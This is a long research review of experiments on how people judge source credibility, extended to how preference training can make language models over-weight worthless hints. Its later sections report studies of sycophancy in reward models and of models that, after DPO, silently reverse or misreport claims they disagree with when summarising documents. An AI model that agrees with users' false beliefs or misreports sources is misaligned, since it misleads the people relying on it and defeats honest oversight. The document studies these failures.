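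Participants rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79), and the scientist was favoured in every country. The difference shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, mainly because more religious participants rated the guru higher. The researchers had originally predicted no overall difference. In a separate survey of 117,191 people, respondents in 140 of 143 countries also trusted scientists more than traditional healers.

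These ratings may not show gullibility, even though 76% of participants put the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale and 55% put the guru's there. The median rating was exactly at the midpoint, which Hoogeveen and colleagues think many participants used to say that they didn't know. Participants also had nothing to gain from being accurate.

The preference for the scientist is easier to defend. A reader can't always tell a meaningless statement from a true one that is too technical to follow, and physicists make many true statements of that kind. If scientists' obscure statements are true more often than gurus' are, it is sensible to rate the scientist's higher. The experiment can't show whether 0.70 points is the right amount, because meaningless statements are neither true nor false, so the ratings can't be checked for accuracy.

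The effect may still not be due to profession alone, because the speakers also had different names, photographs and backgrounds (a chalkboard for the scientist, stars for the guru). A scientist's expertise also covers only some subjects, so readers who can't tell what a statement is about can't check whether the speaker is an expert on it.

Other experiments give clearer evidence that scientific-looking details can sway people even when they carry no information. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant neuroscience or a nonsensical equation made a claim seem better supported, but only to people without training in the field. Replications suggest that a picture of a brain alone may not have this effect.

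### Learning from sources of known reliability

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran avoided the problem of unknown accuracy by telling participants exactly how reliable each source was. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out on 75% of plays and the other on 25%. They didn't know which was which, and they never saw the result of an individual play. After each play, a computerised "feedback agent" reported a win or no win. Agents with three stars were always accurate, those with two stars were accurate 75% of the time, and those with one star 50% of the time. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and their bonus depended on their real winnings, whatever the agents reported.

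The Bayesian benchmark is a learner that starts with no idea how often a machine pays and revises its estimate after each report. If the machine pays with probability *r* and the agent tells the truth with probability *c*, the probability of a reported win is

*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

When *c* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every value of *r*. The one-star agent's reports therefore carry no information about the machine, so the learner should ignore them. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a reported win for the better machine against the worse one. The last column shows what participants did, measured as the increase in the log-odds of choosing the same machine again after a reported win compared with a reported loss.

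| Agent | Tells the truth | Likelihood ratio of a reported win | Effect on repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 100% | 3 | 1.41 |
| Two stars | 75% | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| One star | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

The last two columns use different scales, since choices also depend on memory and habit, but both should show no effect for the one-star agent. Participants ranked the agents correctly, but the one-star agent still influenced them a little. They repeated a choice about five percentage points more often after it reported a win. An earlier study of 104 people found no such effect, but its participants dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three. Keeping track of three pairs may have made useless reports harder to ignore. The instructions also did not explain that an agent that lies half the time is no better than a coin toss.

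Participants departed further from the Bayesian models at the other end of the scale, where they learned more from the three-star agent than the models predicted. Its reports had the most effect when they came just after a one-star report about the same pair. Vidal-Perez and colleagues call this a contrast effect, in which reliable information seems more impressive next to unreliable information. A useless report should not change how much weight a Bayesian learner gives the next one.

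Participants also seemed to believe good news more readily. They learned from the two unreliable agents when the report was a win, but showed no clear sign of learning when it was a loss. They may have dismissed unwelcome reports as lies, but a habit of repeating choices produces a similar pattern. The evidence that low credibility makes the bias worse is mixed. In the main study, the bias was larger for less credible agents only when measured relative to the total amount of learning, and a reviewer of the paper noted that dividing by a smaller total can create such a difference by itself.

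### Motives and publishers

The feedback agents lied at random, whereas real sources usually have something to gain. People take such motives into account to some extent. The wartime Army film changed opinions less among soldiers who thought its purpose was propaganda than among those who thought it was informational. Hovland and Weiss noted, however, that suspicious people may simply be harder to persuade.

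In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. Readers were right to give more weight to the argument that went against his own interest.

People can know about a source's motive and still not correct for it enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants were right to discount their advice but didn't discount it enough to offset the exaggeration.

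A news publisher's name should also help people judge a headline, since some publishers are more accurate than others. Yet in survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans, Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2020 that making the publisher more prominent had little effect on how accurate people thought a headline was. One explanation, more charitable than neglect of the source, is that publishers people distrust tend to run headlines people already find implausible, so the name adds little information. The name did affect judgments when there was a mismatch, such as a distrusted publisher running a plausible headline. Even then, rating the headline as less accurate is a mistake if the story is true.

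### Which of these are errors?

Set against the Bayesian standard, the findings fall into different groups.

| Finding | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources and scientists persuade more | Right direction, size unknown | Trust may reflect moral standing as well as accuracy |
| Participants discount a paid adviser too little | Right direction, wrong size | The advisers changed their advice after disclosure |
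| Random feedback affects choices | Wrong size, since it should have no effect | The smaller study did not find it |
| Fully reliable feedback affects choices too much | Right direction, wrong size | Learners may expect the machines to change |
| Irrelevant neuroscience makes claims look better | Wrong domain | Brain images alone may not do it |
| The gap between good and bad sources narrows over weeks | Forgotten source | A real rise for bad sources needs special conditions |

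Some psychologists would dispute several of these judgments, because participants bring prior beliefs that the experimenter doesn't control. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe models in which people who distrust climate scientists become less convinced of human-caused warming after hearing that scientists agree on it. This response is rational if they believe the scientists are right less often than chance.

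Another reviewer of the slot-machine study similarly objected that its Bayesian models were simple, and that a richer one, with different assumptions about the world or goals other than winning, might reproduce the supposed biases. The paper's results give this some support. Its best-known alternative to the Bayesian account, which lets each agent have its own fixed influence, was a better fit for 71% of participants than a Bayesian model that treated the star ratings as accurate. The figure was only 54%, not clearly different from a tie, against a Bayesian model whose estimates of the two unreliable agents could differ from their star ratings. Perhaps participants didn't quite believe that the one-star agent was useless, since few sources outside a laboratory perform exactly at chance.

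Doubt about the star ratings can't explain why participants responded too strongly to the three-star agent, because that agent always told the truth and no source can be more reliable than that. Participants may instead have expected, from experience in ordinary life, that the machines' payout rates would change, which would justify giving the latest report more weight. But the order effect would need another assumption, and so would the preference for good news, since both Bayesian models predicted a slight bias toward bad news.

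A theorist with enough freedom to choose a person's prior beliefs can make almost any behaviour look rational. The defence is therefore convincing only when someone measures those beliefs separately, for example by asking participants how often they think the one-star agent tells the truth. Even then, it shows only that people reasoned consistently from their beliefs about the source, which may have been inaccurate.

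## Do people let moral character stand in for credibility?

People often let moral character stand in for credibility, especially when they know little else about a source. They rate someone who behaves badly as less competent, even at tasks that seem unrelated to the behaviour. This isn't always a mistake, because some vices are evidence that a person is careless or dishonest. Lowering trust by as much as that evidence warrants is a justified discount. A spillover occurs when a moral impression changes a listener's estimate of the source's accuracy by more than the evidence warrants. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs moral information that has no bearing on honesty or skill, and many experiments don't use any.

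### Immoral acts and judged competence

In *Unethical and Inept?*, Stellar and Willer (2018) first asked 98 people whether a man's private misconduct was relevant to how good he was at his job. 82% called it irrelevant for all three jobs they considered, and 96% said that cheating on his spouse had no bearing on a doctor's competence.

Other participants' ratings of people at work didn't fit this view. In one study, students rated how well a researcher, an investment banker and a teacher would do their jobs, on a scale from 0 to 10. The students rated each one again after learning about something he had done in his private life, such as stealing from a shop or returning an expensive item that had fallen into his bag. Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after an immoral act and rose by 0.37 after a moral one.

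A second study, with 490 students, tested whether any negative information about the man would have the same effect. Some students read that he had been slow or quick to learn a skill unrelated to work, such as swimming or painting.

| What participants learned | Average job rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| He acted immorally | 4.57 |
| He failed to learn a skill | 6.29 |
| He learned a skill quickly | 6.63 |
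| He acted morally | 7.40 |

The moral information had a much larger effect, but theft is also much more serious than failing to learn to swim, and Stellar and Willer did not match the two for severity.

Participants therefore didn't defend the inference. But the people who rejected it were not the ones who made it, and nobody asked those who made it to justify their ratings. Stellar and Willer suggest that people may be unaware of how much moral information influences them. Luttrell, Sacchi and Brambilla (2022) found a similar mismatch in hiring. People said that competence would matter more to them than morality, but information about a job candidate's morality changed their impressions of him more than information about his competence did.

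One good or bad quality in a person affects how people rate that person's other qualities. Edward Thorndike reported in 1920 that when army officers rated their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the ratings were far more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. He called this a halo. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, though the man and his accent were the same in both. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

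Stellar and Willer think a halo effect only partly explains their results. They propose that people take immoral behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence, meaning a poor understanding of other people and social rules. They treat social intelligence as part of competence. As evidence, they report that moral information affected ratings of social traits more than ratings of less social ones. Learning that a man had cheated on a laboratory task also lowered participants' ratings of his competence, even after the researchers controlled for how much participants liked him. Coworkers' ratings of a man's morality affected how competent he was judged to be, but their ratings of his warmth had no clear effect.

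Other results fit this explanation less well. Participants watched a man either share money that another player had entrusted to him or keep it all, and then guessed how well he would build a tower. Stellar and Willer expected his selfishness to matter more if he built the tower with a group, but it mattered just as much when he worked alone. In their last study, telling participants that the man was highly socially intelligent reduced the gap between the moral and the immoral man from 0.88 points to 0.30. They say this eliminated the effect, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

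Most of these ratings don't show whether people had good reason to judge someone less competent or let moral disapproval spill over into that judgment. Theft and infidelity both involve some deceit, and "how good is he at his job?" can cover reliability as well as skill, so a banker who steals may be a worse banker even if he understands finance perfectly. Stellar and Willer say that they did not test whether the inference was accurate. They also did not ask anyone to believe or reject a claim.

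The formula for expertise and honesty shows how much such an inference could matter if people did carry it over to claims. Suppose the assault conviction makes the listener lower their estimate of the pharmacologist's expertise from 0.9 to 0.8. The shift in log-odds then falls from 1.52 to 1.05, so the listener discounts the report by almost a third for no good reason.

The effect probably weakens when people have good information about competence. Stellar and Willer either described all their targets as moderately competent or gave no information about their competence. MarketingProfs' *Do Consumers Care More About Businesses' Competence or Morality?* describes another study, in which 382 people chose between a highly competent personal trainer with poor morals and a highly moral but less competent one. Most chose the competent trainer, though people can prefer a skilled trainer without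 believing everything he tells them.

### Nice informants and knowledgeable ones

Researchers have tested more directly whom children believe. In *When do children trust the expert?* (2013), Asheley Landrum, Candice Mills and Angie Johnston introduced three- to five-year-olds to twin brothers, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles. The brothers gave different names for the same unfamiliar object, and the children said who was right. When they knew nothing about the brothers' character, four- and five-year-olds modestly favored the one with the relevant expertise.

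The researchers then made one brother nice and the other nasty through facial expression, body language and tone of voice. The children now accepted the nice brother's answer 70% of the time and preferred the relevant expert only if he was also nice (Jarrett, 2013, *Young children trust kindness over expertise*). The children might have assumed that an expert on bicycles also knew something about eagles, so in a third experiment the researchers said explicitly that one man had no relevant expertise. Children chose the nice man's answers 62% of the time, and only 65% if he was also the expert.

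Later work makes this look less general. *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?* (Johnston, Mills and Landrum, 2015) had 187 children choose between a competent but mean informant and an incompetent but nice one. The children believed the two equally often when they had to infer competence from past behaviour, but favoured the competent one when they were told which one was competent. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six. Where knowledge and social qualities conflicted, three-year-olds showed no preference, while four- to six-year-olds generally favoured the more knowledgeable informant.

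Young children therefore don't always put kindness first, and they make better use of knowledge as they get older and when it is easy to recognise. Even a child who prefers the nice man may be reasoning well. Someone who scowls at a child might enjoy giving the wrong answer, so meanness can be evidence about honesty toward that child. And a child who doesn't understand what an eagle expert is can hardly use his expertise. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) favour a simpler explanation: children rely on rough general impressions, expecting nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. We can't tell which explanation is right from the children's choices alone. An experiment could test this by having a mean informant answer without knowing that a child is listening, so that he has no opportunity to mislead the child.

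### Political allies and coloured shapes

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) came closer to isolating a spillover. Participants learned about four sources, which were computer programs presented as earlier participants. Two usually agreed with the participant on political statements, and two usually disagreed. Participants also saw each source classify 20 coloured shapes as "blaps" or not, with feedback on whether each answer was right. In each political pair, one source was right 80% of the time and the other was guessing.

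In the next stage, participants classified new shapes, chose which of two sources to consult, and could then change their answer. They expected a bonus for good performance. The table gives the results for the 97 people who completed the first experiment. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Correct on shapes | Rated competence at shapes (0 to 100) | Share of choices | Answers changed after disagreement |
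|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 80% | 75 | 33% | 62% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 50% | 69 | 30% | 57% |
| Opposed, accurate | 80% | 63 | 24% | 58% |
| Opposed, guessing | 50% | 56 | 13% | 42% |

Participants rated a like-minded source who was guessing as better at the task than a source with opposing views who was right four times out of five, and they consulted the guesser more often. In a second experiment with 101 people, participants again rated the guesser higher (67 against 62), but the difference in how often they consulted the two sources (27% against 23%) could have been due to chance.

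The sources had no apparent reason to lie about shapes, so the discount is hard to explain as a judgment about honesty. A reasonable prior belief that allies are more competent can't explain much of it either. Suppose a listener starts out thinking each source is equally likely to be 80% accurate or guessing, and remembers all 20 results. If the source got 16 right, the listener should conclude that 80% accuracy is about 47 times as likely as guessing. If it got 10 right, guessing is about 87 times as likely as 80% accuracy. Starting with a slightly higher opinion of political allies would barely change either conclusion.

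However, participants had to remember those results and may not have kept count. Marks and colleagues also let people continue only if they could correctly say which sources were more similar to them, and 57 of the 154 people in the first experiment failed. Participants did not have to show that they knew which sources were accurate. This selection favoured people who had paid attention to similarity, so the effect may be smaller among people in general. Political agreement is also not quite the same as moral standing, because participants may have thought their allies were better people or just cleverer.

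Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, point out a problem with the figures for changed answers. Participants chose whom to hear from, so those who heard from an opposed source may have differed from those who didn't. In their own experiment, they assigned the adviser. The 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans rated the accuracy of nonpolitical headlines, saw a rating from a voter of one party or the other, and could then revise theirs. The advice on each headline always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, whatever the adviser's party.

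Democrats moved their ratings less toward advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans showed no such bias. Raising the maximum bonus for an accurate final rating from one cent to ten dollars didn't reduce the Democrats' bias. Zhang and Rand conclude that the Democrats sincerely believed Republicans were worse at rating headlines and were not sacrificing accuracy to avoid agreeing with an opponent. The belief was false, since the two groups rated the headlines about equally well. After learning that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants shifted their beliefs in that party's favour by about 19 percentage points.

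The Democrats might have sincerely inferred that Republicans were incompetent because they disliked them, which would still be a spillover, or they might have generalised from what they had heard about Republicans and political news. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does suggest that a plain statement of someone's record can correct a mistaken estimate more easily than results people have to tally for themselves.

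### Who issues a correction

Trustworthiness also seems to matter more than expertise when a source corrects an earlier report. People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false. In *Correcting Erroneous Inferences in Memory*, Guillory and Geraci (2013) had participants read a story about a politician accused of taking bribes, followed by a correction. Participants relied less on the accusation when the correction came from a trustworthy source, but the source's expertise made no clear difference. Ecker and Antonio (2021) repeated the comparison in *Can You Believe It?* and also found an effect of trustworthiness but not expertise. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, and even those from highly credible sources only partly reduced the false claim's influence.

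This pattern differs from the halo in Thorndike's ratings. Trustworthiness here mainly means honesty, so people were right to use it. They may have been wrong to neglect expertise, which should matter a great deal when the source is honest.

Expertise in a general subject may still be of little use in judging a claim about a particular event. A professor of political science has no special knowledge of whether a certain politician took a bribe, while an honest witness might, so readers who gave little weight to the professor's title would be judging expertise correctly. The trustworthiness ratings are also ambiguous, since people may call a source trustworthy partly because they approve of it. To separate honesty from approval, an experiment would need a source that participants dislike but have good reason to think truthful, such as a cruel man with a long record of accurate testimony.

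### Attacks on the person

Arguments that attack a person give another test of whether people use moral information sensibly. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler Did It!*, studied the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. In Bayesian terms, the argument is stronger the more likely Hitler was to favour a bad policy than a good one. If he favoured 60% of bad policies and 20% of good ones, his support would triple the odds that a policy was bad.

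In two of their three experiments, the researchers asked participants for these probabilities and used them to calculate how convincing the argument should be. In the third, they provided the frequencies. Participants' ratings of the argument closely matched the calculations in all three experiments, so people were not simply rejecting anything connected with an evil man.

Hitler's values are evidence about the policy because whether a policy is good is partly a moral question. His honesty isn't relevant, because he isn't testifying to anything. His values would be much weaker evidence on a factual question. Researchers in Nazi Germany published some of the early studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and the regime campaigned against tobacco. Someone who dismissed the link because of who promoted it would have been wrong. The experiments don't show whether people who handle the policy argument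 well would avoid this mistake.

*The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists* (Barnes and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims followed by criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. An attack on the scientist could reduce agreement with a claim as much as criticism of the evidence did. An allegation of a conflict of interest could reduce agreement as much as an allegation of fraud.

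Equal effects can be rational, because readers usually can't inspect the data themselves. Made-up results make a scientist's report as worthless as a badly flawed experiment does.

The equal effect of fraud and conflict-of-interest allegations is harder to justify. A scientist who takes money from a company may still report results honestly, while one who faked them has already been dishonest. Perhaps readers treated the conflict of interest too harshly, or they doubted the allegation of fraud. Barnes and colleagues can't tell whether readers lowered their trust too much without knowing how accurate readers thought such scientists were. Both allegations bear on honesty, so comparing them doesn't test whether readers also distrust scientists for moral failings unrelated to honesty. An allegation that the scientist was cruel to his neighbours would have been a better test.

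### Why this matters for language models

In preference training, human raters often judge a model's answers directly. Suppose one answer accepts a disreputable company's claim because the company's measurements are sound, and another dismisses the claim because of the company's reputation. A rater who can't check the measurements may prefer the second answer for the same reason that participants underrated the shape-sorting skills of their political opponents. If another model does the rating, it may have learned the same preference from people.

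Telling raters to ignore a source's morals may not stop them from using morals to judge credibility. Most people in Stellar and Willer's first survey already thought private misconduct was irrelevant to competence, but others still used it when they judged particular people. Giving raters the source's record of accuracy might work better, since Zhang and Rand found that a short summary of past performance changed people's estimates.

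A model could also learn these habits before anyone rates its answers, because people who let moral impressions affect their judgments of competence write the books, articles and forum posts used in pretraining. If a finished assistant underrates a disreputable expert, its base model may have done so too, and preference training may have strengthened the tendency, weakened it or left it unchanged.

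## How could rewarding preferred answers change the weight given to a source?

Preference training can make a model give more weight to every source, including useless ones, even if no rater wants this. A reward that tends to be higher when the answer matches a suggestion in the prompt is enough to cause the effect. We can calculate its size from the usual training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

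### Why a reward adds R/β to the log-odds

Suppose a prompt contains a four-option question and a hint that someone favours one option. Training gives the model a reward *R* when it chooses the suggested option and nothing otherwise. It also subtracts a penalty equal to *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A large *β* keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

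Let *p*₀ be the starting model's probability of choosing the suggested option on this prompt, and *p* the trained model's. The penalty is smallest if the other three options keep their relative proportions, so training only has to choose *p*. It maximises

*Rp* − *β*[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))]

Raising *p* slightly gains *R* per unit of probability. It costs *β* times the difference between the new log-odds and the old. The best *p* is where the gain equals the cost, which gives

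new log-odds = old log-odds + *R*/*β*

With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, training adds about 1.67 to the log-odds of the suggested answer, which multiplies its odds by about 5.3. A starting probability of 10% rises to 37%, 50% to 84%, and 90% to 98%.

This shift depends only on the reward and the penalty, whereas the shift under Bayes' rule depends on the source's accuracy. Even for a source that guesses, training would produce the same shift as Bayes' rule would for a source that is right 64% of the time. The same reasoning applies to DPO, which starts from the same objective but uses raters' preferences in place of an explicit reward. In practice, developers stop training before it reaches this optimum, so *R*/*β* is an idealisation.

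### The finished model's response to a hint

The quantity *R*/*β* compares the trained model with the starting model on the same prompt. Most experimenters have only the finished model, and they compare its answers with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two comparisons with an exact identity:

final response = initial response + training update − drift

The initial response is how much the hint changed the log-odds of the suggested answer before training. The training update is how much training raised those log-odds on the prompt with the hint, and drift is how much it raised them on the same question without the hint. Drift occurs even if training never includes a question without a hint, because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt. Drift is subtracted because the hint accounts for less of the trained model's preference if the model already favours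 the answer without it.

Here is an invented example with a professor and a dog, in units of log-odds.

| | Professor | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Initial response | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training update | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Drift, subtracted | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Final response | 1.3 | 0.8 |

When the finished model would give an answer 25% of the time without a hint, the professor's hint raises this to 55% and the dog's raises it to 43%. In the starting model, the professor's hint would have raised an answer from 25% to 35%, and the dog's would have left it at 25%.

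The professor still has 0.5 more influence than the dog, but the dog's influence has risen from zero to about three-fifths of the professor's. Training therefore left the model's sensitivity to credibility unchanged if a researcher measures it as the difference between the two sources' influence, but reduced it sharply if they measure it as the ratio.

By the Bayesian standard, if professors are right 60% of the time on such questions, their word should add 1.5, so training has moved the professor's effect on the model closer to the correct amount. The dog should add nothing, so the rise in its effect to 0.8 is an error.

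Drift is the same for both sources because both are compared with the same question without a hint, so it cancels when we subtract one source's effect from the other's. If training changes the difference between the professor and the dog, the training update must have been larger for one of them.

### A small model trained to follow hints

Guo and colleagues had no suitable checkpoints for measuring these parts in the released models they tested, so they trained a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on an artificial task. Each of the task's 800 questions stood for a four-step random process that ended in one of four answers. The model's input was only an eight-digit number identifying the question and, in some cases, a hint naming an answer and a source.

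In the first phase, the model learned to estimate closely how probable each answer was and how much each source's hint should change that probability. The weak source was right 25% of the time, which is chance, so the correct shift for its hints was 0. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, so the correct shift was 1.

In the second phase, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the suggested answer, with *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.6 for both sources. After 5,000 updates, the weak source's hints had a substantial positive effect, even though the model had previously learned that they were worthless. The strong source's hints still had a larger effect. The model's answers to questions without hints had also drifted, though this phase included no such questions.

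Drift made the effects of the two sources look more alike. Among answers with a probability between 10% and 90% without a hint, those that responded strongly to one source also tended to respond strongly to the other, with a correlation of 0.80. When Guo and colleagues added the drift back, the correlation fell to 0.32. So if a model seems easily swayed on certain questions regardless of the source, this may be partly because its answers without hints changed. But the result depends on which answers are included. Across all 3,200 question-answer pairs, adding the drift back raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.92, because of a small group of answers that the random processes could never produce.

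In the experiment, rewarding hint-following equally for all sources was enough to give influence to a worthless source. This doesn't establish that the same thing happened in any released model. Guo and colleagues chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its response curves looked like those of real language models, so the resemblance is not independent evidence for their explanation.

### Where would the reward come from?

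A reward for agreeing with an unreliable source most likely comes from raters preferring answers that agree with the user. A reward model then learns this preference, even though developers don't deliberately reward such agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference dataset for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

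The researchers also tested the preference model (or reward model) used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

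Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In a standard reward model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. If, 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and training adds 0.41/*β* to the log-odds of agreeing. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would then agree 36% of the time when *β* is 0.5 and 94% when *β* is 0.1.

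Real answers of each kind vary in score, so Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition. It compares the average of e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is an answer's score, over the starting model's agreeing answers with the same average over its correcting answers. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing average is larger. The log-odds of agreeing rise by the logarithm of the agreeing average divided by the correcting average. If every agreeing answer scores *R* more than every correction, this increase is *R*/*β*.

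When the penalty is strong, this condition depends on which kind of answer has the higher mean score, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. The mean score is then 1 for corrections and 0.05 for agreeing answers. With *β* = 1, training makes agreement slightly rarer, but with a weaker penalty of *β* = 0.5, it multiplies the odds of agreement by about 30.

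A given shift in log-odds, whether from evidence or from training, barely changes the answers of a model that is already confident, so training should mostly change answers to questions the starting model was unsure about.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in public reward models. For each prompt with a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on 30–40% of the prompts. Optimising for the reward model, by generating more candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

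More recent reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions that each model could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

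However, human raters may not be the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks of them.

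AI judges can introduce a similar bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it suppressed it. This gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

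All these studies measured agreement with the user, which Kumar and Chopra distinguish from deference to an outside source. When a user writes "my dog thinks the answer is C", the model may treat C as the answer the user would like to hear, so a reward for pleasing users could easily increase the weight it gives that suggestion. The same reward would increase the weight of a web page the assistant found only if the model had learned a broader habit of accepting whatever the prompt suggests.

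### From safety data to moral valence

Safety data might explain why a model would give too much weight to a source's morals, which the reward for agreement doesn't. If raters prefer answers in which the model distances itself from disreputable speakers, training would make the model less likely to accept a claim about grapefruit from the pharmacologist with the assault conviction.

By the same calculation, if accepting a disreputable speaker's claim lowers the reward by *D*, the log-odds of accepting it fall by *D*/*β*, whatever the speaker's expertise. Suppose *D*/*β* is 1. Before the conviction, the pharmacologist's word justified raising the log-odds by 1.52. After it, allowing for slightly lower honesty, the figure is perhaps 1.41, but the model would raise them by only about 0.4. The word of a neighbour with expertise 0.6 and honesty 0.9 justifies an increase of about 0.3, so if the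 neighbour had a similar conviction, the model would treat the neighbour's word as evidence against the claim.

Safety data might teach a model to discount claims because the speaker is disreputable, but this is a hypothesis and the evidence for it is indirect. In a typical safety example, a disreputable speaker is likely to be saying something false or dangerous, such as an extremist making a racist claim about intelligence. A good answer rejects the claim because it is false, but a model could get the same reward by rejecting it because of who said it. The model would learn the difference only from examples in which disreputable people say true things.

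Models sometimes learn superficial lessons of this kind. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), safety datasets often pair stock refusals with harmful prompts, so a model can learn to associate refusal with the wording of those prompts and refuse harmless requests that share it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes earlier work that traced such mistaken refusals to models' attention to harmful-looking words. A speaker's criminal record could act as a similar cue, but this evidence is about refusing requests, which differs from disbelieving a speaker.

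In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the hypothesis by asking models to summarise documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Each document had two otherwise identical versions, one with a claim the model agreed with and one with a claim that contradicted it. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was 6.3 percentage points less likely to report a claim faithfully when it disagreed with it. After DPO, the gap was 26.1 points. The 70-billion-parameter model often reversed the claim without saying so. On safety topics, it did this in 6.2% of cases before DPO and 46.9% after.

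Zahraei and colleagues suggest that training on preference pairs penalises a model much more for repeating a harmful claim than for misreporting a document. Two interventions partly support this. When they retrained a model without safety data, faithfulness on safety topics improved by 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 7.5 after DPO, but the overall gap after DPO only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. When they rebuilt the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7. Tülu 3's reward model generally preferred faithful summaries, but it did so in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics such as politics.

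Safety data can therefore change how a model reports someone else's claims. However, the documents contained false claims from apparently respectable institutions, while the hypothesis is about true claims from disreputable people. The models also had to report the claims, not decide whether to believe them. A model can misreport a claim it would judge correctly if asked, or report a claim accurately and still underrate its source.

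Reward models can also reflect moral and social attitudes unrelated to safety data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers that trust members of some group, training could produce a discount like the one in the hypothesis, but with a different cause.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions about how a model's use of sources should change from stage to stage.

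| Stage | If training rewards following suggestions | If safety data teach a moral discount |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A useless source adds nothing beyond the effect of mentioning an answer | Any moral discount comes from the pretraining text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weight rises only if the example answers go along with suggestions | A discount appears if the examples reject disreputable speakers |
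| Preference training | All sources gain about the same log-odds, and more if *β* is small | Disreputable sources lose weight compared with equally accurate respectable ones |
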